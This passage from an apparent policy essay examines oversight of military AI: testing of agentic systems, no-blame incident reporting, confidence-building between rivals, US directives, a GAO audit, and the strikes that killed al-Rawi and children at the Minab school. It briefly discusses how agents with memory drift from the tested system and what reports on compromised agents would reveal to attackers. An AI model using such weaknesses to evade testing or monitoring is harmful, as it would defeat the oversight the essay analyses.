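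So a legislator needs more detail than Bloomberg printed, and much of that detail would also help an enemy. A government could still tell the public what standard a system had to meet and whether it did, and give the breakdown only to people with clearance. It would have to keep reporting, because results go out of date. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* includes a warning that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use.

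Independent researchers have to work without the test results. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) collects 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones. It focuses on AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools and memory. Established tests rely on several assumptions, including that the system in the field is the one the testers examined. An agent that remembers earlier work may no longer match the system that was tested, even if nobody has updated it.

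Richard and colleagues stress that classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Their conclusions therefore apply only to the public record, and an official who knows they are wrong about a particular system may not be free to correct them. Still, they found a serious weakness by reading about test methods, without seeing any system's score. A military that publishes its methods can get this kind of criticism without paying for it. Enemies can read the criticism too, but knowing about a general weakness in how people test agents is not enough to fool a specific one.

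When states buy military AI, they seem to want the sort of access from suppliers that they are reluctant to give to outsiders. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* describes an exercise that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran at five regional meetings in 2025. Participants played officials buying three military AI systems in a hurry, and each voted for three of ten safeguards per system. Full access to training data, testing methods and laboratory history was among the most popular choices for all three. Few voted for regular audits of the electronic warfare system by an independent third party. The votes do not represent national positions.

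### Incident data and the aviation model

People who want militaries to share information about AI failures often point to civil aviation, which has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Under international rules, states investigate accidents and serious incidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. The United States has also had a voluntary system for reporting lesser problems since 1976. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it to NASA, which runs the system for the aviation regulator but cannot punish anyone. NASA's analysts may call the pilot for details before they remove identifying information and add the report to a public database. Unless the report concerns a crime or an accident, the regulator will not use it against the pilot, and it normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

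Much of this would work inside a single armed force. Britain's Defence Accident Investigation Branch already conducts no-blame safety investigations, and the Ministry of Defence expects that these may include accidents involving AI. In its 2025 progress report, the ministry favours placing responsible AI officers in military units, where they would report AI incidents much as safety officers report mishaps.

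No-blame reporting helps a military learn from mistakes but makes it harder to hold people accountable, so unlawful harm needs a separate process. The US Air Force holds two inquiries after a serious crash. Witnesses can speak to a safety board in confidence, while an accident board publishes its report and gathers evidence that a court can use. A similar split could work for AI, provided that nobody could avoid an investigation into a suspected war crime by reporting it as a safety problem.

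Allies could also pool reports, especially if they had bought the same software from the same company. The model mostly wouldn't work between rivals. Airlines all want fewer crashes and fly many of the same aircraft, but a military may benefit from its rival's failures. There is also no obvious equivalent of NASA that both sides would trust. Removing identities wouldn't help much, because so few armed forces operate a given system that a description of the failure could reveal whose it was. Anonymous reports would also omit the information most useful in a crisis, when a government whose ship has just been hit needs to know who owned the drone and whether anyone ordered the attack.

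A detailed report is also dangerous if it leaks. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked 23 experts, mostly from civilian research and industry, what a report on a compromised AI agent should contain. Their list includes what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it used and how much autonomy it had. The same details that investigators would need to reconstruct an attack could help someone repeat it. The experts also warned about leaks and attacks on the reporting system itself. A shared database of military AI failures would be an obvious target for spies.

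It helps to divide an incident file by what a rival could do with each part.

| Part of the file | What a rival could do with it | Widest sensible audience |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and type of craft | Little, if its own forces saw the event | The rival, and later the public |
| Statement that nobody ordered the act | Hold back from retaliating, or suspect a lie | The rival |
| Cause in general terms, such as lost navigation | Guess at a weakness | Allies, with yearly totals for the public |
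| Weather, sensor and model version | Recreate the failure | Allies using the same system |
| Full logs and inputs | Design inputs that fool the model | Cleared investigators |

The proposals for exchange that have gained some support are near the top of this table. Afina reported that participants in UNIDIR's consultations mentioned shared incident reports and hotlines as confidence-building measures, and a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley included both in its list of measures for AI. The REAIM signatories only encouraged states to exchange lessons learned. Yearly totals would reveal little sensitive information, but they would mean little unless states counted the same things. A force whose members readily reported near misses would also look worse than one whose members were afraid to report them.

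### Confidence-building between rivals

The most developed proposal for rivals is modelled on a Cold War agreement. By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were regularly harassing each other, and sometimes they collided. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the two governments promised to keep their ships clear of each other's formations, avoid simulated attacks and signal their manoeuvres. They also agreed to exchange information about collisions and other incidents through naval attachés, and their navies met every year to review complaints.

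In *AI and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. States could agree on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near one another's forces, and set up a channel for explaining incidents. Neither side would have to reveal how its systems work, just as the 1972 agreement did not require either navy to share its ship designs.

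Dangerous encounters at sea became less common after the 1972 agreement, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. Each navy could see whether the other was following the rules, which made the agreement easier to sustain. A rival could also see an uncrewed ship come too close, but it could not see why, and a government that ordered a provocation could blame the software. A record of prompt and believable explanations might make that lie riskier, because a government caught lying would find it harder to convince anyone after a real malfunction. Rules about distance and signals therefore look more promising than explanations of cause.

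Informal contacts may be needed before governments agree to share information. UNIDIR (2026) described meeting a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing during the REAIM summit to discuss good practice in confidence-building. The centre also holds a dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington. Experts in such talks can test ideas without committing their governments, though this also means they can't promise that their governments will share anything.

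### Pledges about nuclear weapons

Some nuclear powers have disclosed a policy that tells an enemy almost nothing useful. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The second statement brought in China, but its wording is narrower, because the 2022 promise also covers the information behind the decision. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, the Biden–Xi statement might still be satisfied, because the president would have made the decision personally.

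Neither statement gives an enemy much help in defeating a weapon. Other governments can't easily verify the pledges, because inspectors would need access to some of the most secret software in the world, and engineers could change it after the inspectors left. The pledges may still be useful, because officials inside each government can cite them when a colleague proposes more automation, and because they make a reversal more embarrassing if it becomes public.

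Even so, states have found it hard to turn the principle into a shared text. In November 2025, the United States and Russia opposed two UN resolutions on military AI, one of which was about the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Three years earlier, under a different president, the United States had promised to keep humans in control. Its vote does not prove that its practice has changed, and nobody outside the American government can check.

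## Can secret systems be held to account from the inside?

Closed oversight should work best in a country with detailed rules, professional auditors and a legislature that controls spending. The United States has all three, and enough about them is public to show how they work in practice.

### The American rules on paper

Four documents have set most of the rules since 2022.

| Document | Who receives reports | Status in late 2026 |
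|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI pathway (2022) | Pentagon offices | In use, partly unfinished |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senior Pentagon officials | Applies until an ordered replacement takes effect |
| National security memorandum and framework (2024) | The president's national security adviser | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | The Deputy Secretary monthly, the Secretary quarterly | In force |

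Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the strictest of them. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. By then lawyers must have reviewed the weapon, and testers must have tried it in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures. If engineers later change the algorithm or the intended targets substantially, the process starts again. The Deputy Secretary can waive all this in cases of "urgent military need".

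Systems like Maven don't need this review, the most senior check in the American system, even though this kind of software has raised most of the recent questions about civilian deaths. Under the directive, a weapon whose software finds and prioritises targets counts as "semi-autonomous" as long as an operator chooses among them. Semi-autonomous weapons still need testing and a legal review, but they are exempt from the senior review.

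The directive does not require anyone to report to Congress or the public, but Congress has partly filled that gap by law. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. A law passed in December 2024 also requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

The public has learned much less. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review (Breaking Defense, 2023). When campaigners asked again in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through it, an official replied that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems" (Human Rights Watch, 2023), although a yes or no would have given an enemy little help.

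The 2022 pathway covers military AI more broadly and divides the work of applying the department's ethical principles into 64 tasks. Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and required agencies to list their "high-impact" uses every year. Donald Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", according to ExecutiveGov. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons, according to *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026).

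Commentators disagree about the direction of the new policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the same memorandum, together with an executive order on AI security, as a more careful stance.

In the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026), told his staff that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted soldiers to have new commercial models within 30 days of public release. He also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Read literally, this waiver power could cover parts of Directive 3000.09, which is department policy rather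 than statute, though the strategy doesn't mention the directive.

Hegseth required officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions. He did not ask them to count malfunctions or civilian harm, so his deputy could receive excellent monthly figures on a system that regularly misidentifies vehicles.

### The GAO audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 after two years of work, covers how the Pentagon applies its own principles. Officials told the auditors that the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. They also said the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Civilian agencies must submit inventories of their AI uses, but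 the Defense Department is exempt, as GAO noted in an earlier review.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Cyber Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and asked each about one use of AI. One of these uses was automatic target recognition. The ten uses make up less than 3% of the reported total, and GAO warned against generalizing from them to the rest.

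Four of the ten respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, six guidelines from 2021 on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. This may be less serious than it sounds, because Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets came from a memo, which is weaker than a department instruction. Still, if nobody writes a principle into a system's requirements, the contractor has no reason to build it in and the testers have no reason to check for it.

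Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment. This uncertainty may matter more for accountability than the missing requirements.

The Pentagon authorised ten Responsible AI posts in 2023 to fix such problems, but by February 2026 it had filled only three. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that in that period they ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration", as quoted in *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) on the blog Bot Mutiny. The council has met since, but it has no charter that sets how often it must meet. In April 2026, 29 of the pathway's 64 tasks were still incomplete.

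GAO established all this from documents, interviews and survey answers, and published the results without revealing how to fool a sensor. That supports the case for outside audit. But the respondents were describing their own projects. The method could show whether an office had planned to monitor a target recogniser, but not how often the recogniser was wrong or whether operators in the field noticed. A Marine Corps respondent also said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, so staff working on the most sensitive systems may have had the least help.

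The survey closed in August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy and the war with Iran. GAO's findings therefore describe a slower Pentagon than today's, which wants to install new models within a month.

The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed. Its response to an older recommendation, to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce, is better evidence. GAO said that by September 2025 the department had sent no new information since the previous year's plan. GAO can keep a recommendation open indefinitely, but only Congress can force the department to act on it.

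### What legislators may see

The law often allows even legislators with access to secrets to see only the general picture. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared six oversight bodies (Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, the US congressional intelligence committees, India's defence committee, and their counterparts in Germany, France and Australia). By their reading, at most one could lawfully receive notice, within 72 hours, that its government had authorised an autonomous cyber weapon.

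They argue the statutes that give these bodies access to classified material often also stop them from examining particular ongoing operations. Britain's committee, for example, can demand secret documents from the intelligence agencies, but under the Justice and Security Act 2013 it can normally consider an operation only after the operation has ended. India's committee has no statutory right to classified operational briefings.

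This is a legal argument about cyber weapons, and other lawyers may read the statutes differently. It may also understate how much information American legislators receive, because a separate US law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive military cyber operations. Malik and colleagues scored the intelligence committees, but the defence committees have more say over a programme like Maven.

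There are two decent reasons for keeping legislators away from live operations, and neither applies once the operation is over. A leak could get soldiers killed, and a committee that knew about a strike in advance might find it awkward to criticise it afterwards.

Malik and colleagues propose that the notice identify the targets and the foreseeable harm to others, and confirm that someone assessed proportionality. The committee could then hold a closed session to question the technical staff who did the review. Malik and colleagues think it is easier to write a misleading summary than to keep a false story straight under questioning. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that they know of no direct test of it in classified oversight.

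### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

All these arrangements assume the records exist. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. That month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped find targets for the strikes.

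The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as al-Rawi and asked whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described.

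These answers are hard to reconcile. If the investigators had a record of how the target was chosen, the command should have been able to tell whether Maven was involved. Without such a record, finding no indication of AI means very little. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments, says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. So it's quite possible that nobody had asked whether AI was involved, and therefore that nobody was concealing the answer.

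Better record-keeping could fill a gap like this. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven, has since created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If a target's strike file included that label, and the form for assessing civilian harm had a line for it, the next spokesperson could answer the question in a few minutes.

Al-Rawi's family received a condolence letter, dated January 2025, that did not explain how he died. His brother told Airwars that the US military had paid them nothing. Many families don't even get an admission of responsibility, but this one fell well short of what his family would consider accountability.

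### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls differ. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports about 120 children killed. Alaska Native News' *Five Months After US Bombing of Iranian Elementary School* (2026) reports more than 150 schoolchildren and over a dozen teachers killed. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports 168 civilians killed. The last two figures may well agree, since Alaska Native News lists pupils and teachers separately and Press TV gives a single total.

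The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. A separate intelligence review was behind schedule in July. Newsweek also reported that Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, but none of these reports establishes that Maven proposed the school as a target.

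Public information about the cause comes from leaks. In September Bloomberg reported on the unreleased findings. According to Press TV's retelling, *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), officials involved in the inquiry said the military knew within hours that it was responsible. Press TV has an obvious interest in the story, but American press reports citing US officials also blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

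Palantir and the officials could both be right. Suppose an old database still listed the building as military, the software passed that entry along, and a hurried officer assumed someone had checked it. The software would have worked as designed, and people would still have relied on it too much. To find out whether anything like this happened, an investigator would need to know how old the entry was, what the screen showed and who dismissed the warnings.

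In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the Iran school strike, and senators wanted an unclassified account (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released one.

The Pentagon has accounted for an earlier strike more fully. In October 2015, an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Within seven months, the military had published a redacted investigation of about 3,000 pages and disciplined 16 people, though it charged none of them with a crime. The investigation covered crew errors and faulty equipment, and the military released it while the war was still going on. The Pentagon could similarly leave sensor details out of an account of Minab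 and still explain whether software proposed the school as a target and who approved the strike.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known allegations about AI targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972 described two systems. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, which Yuval Abraham wrote about in an April 2024 article, rates people by their apparent links to armed groups.

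Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred, found the system wrong in about 10% of cases, and approved it anyway. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

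The army denied this, telling The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

Both sides accept that software combines data on individuals and that officers consult the result, but they disagree on whether the officers really checked it. Six sources with direct experience are substantial evidence, though they may not have seen how other units worked. The army's reply describes what its rules require, which doesn't show what tired officers did in the first weeks of the war.

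An auditor could probably settle much of this from logs. If the system recorded when each name appeared and when someone approved it, the auditor could work out the typical time between the two without learning anything about Israel's sources. The army has not published such figures. It has a body that examines exceptional incidents, but case-by-case inquiries could easily miss a practice applied to thousands of names, because that practice would be routine.

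### What suppliers know about their own models

The companies that build military AI are also insiders. In 2018 Google employees discovered that their company was building image recognition for Maven. Thousands signed a letter of protest, some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Palantir took over the work, as Airwars notes, and Maven grew. The protest changed who built the system, and the public learned a good deal from it about a programme that few people had heard of.

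Microsoft had trouble finding out what the Israeli military was doing with its technology. In May 2025, after protests by staff, it said it had found no evidence that the military had used the technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. In August, The Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft looked again, found support for parts of the story in its own business records, and in September cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

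A supplier can notice that a customer is storing an enormous amount of data, even without reading it. But Microsoft's first review missed what journalists with inside sources found, and the company could act only because the data was on its own machines.

Anthropic can apparently see even less. Palantir's Maven Smart System uses Anthropic's Claude model, and Airwars reported in March 2026 that American forces were using the system to help with targeting in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web.

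By then Anthropic was in open conflict with the Pentagon. It had refused to remove limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", and in October Anthropic asked a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to that label, according to Bot Mutiny.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that voters elect the government and can remove it, while nobody elected Anthropic to decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Hegseth's strategy therefore requires the words "any lawful use" in new AI contracts. NSPM-11 even orders agencies to end contracts with companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). But the military itself usually decides whether a use is lawful, and a supplier that can't see how its product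 is used has no basis for disagreeing.

Even the military lacks full information about the AI it uses. An Air Force respondent told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. To investigate a bad strike, someone might need both the company's records of how the model was trained and the military's records of what the operator asked it.
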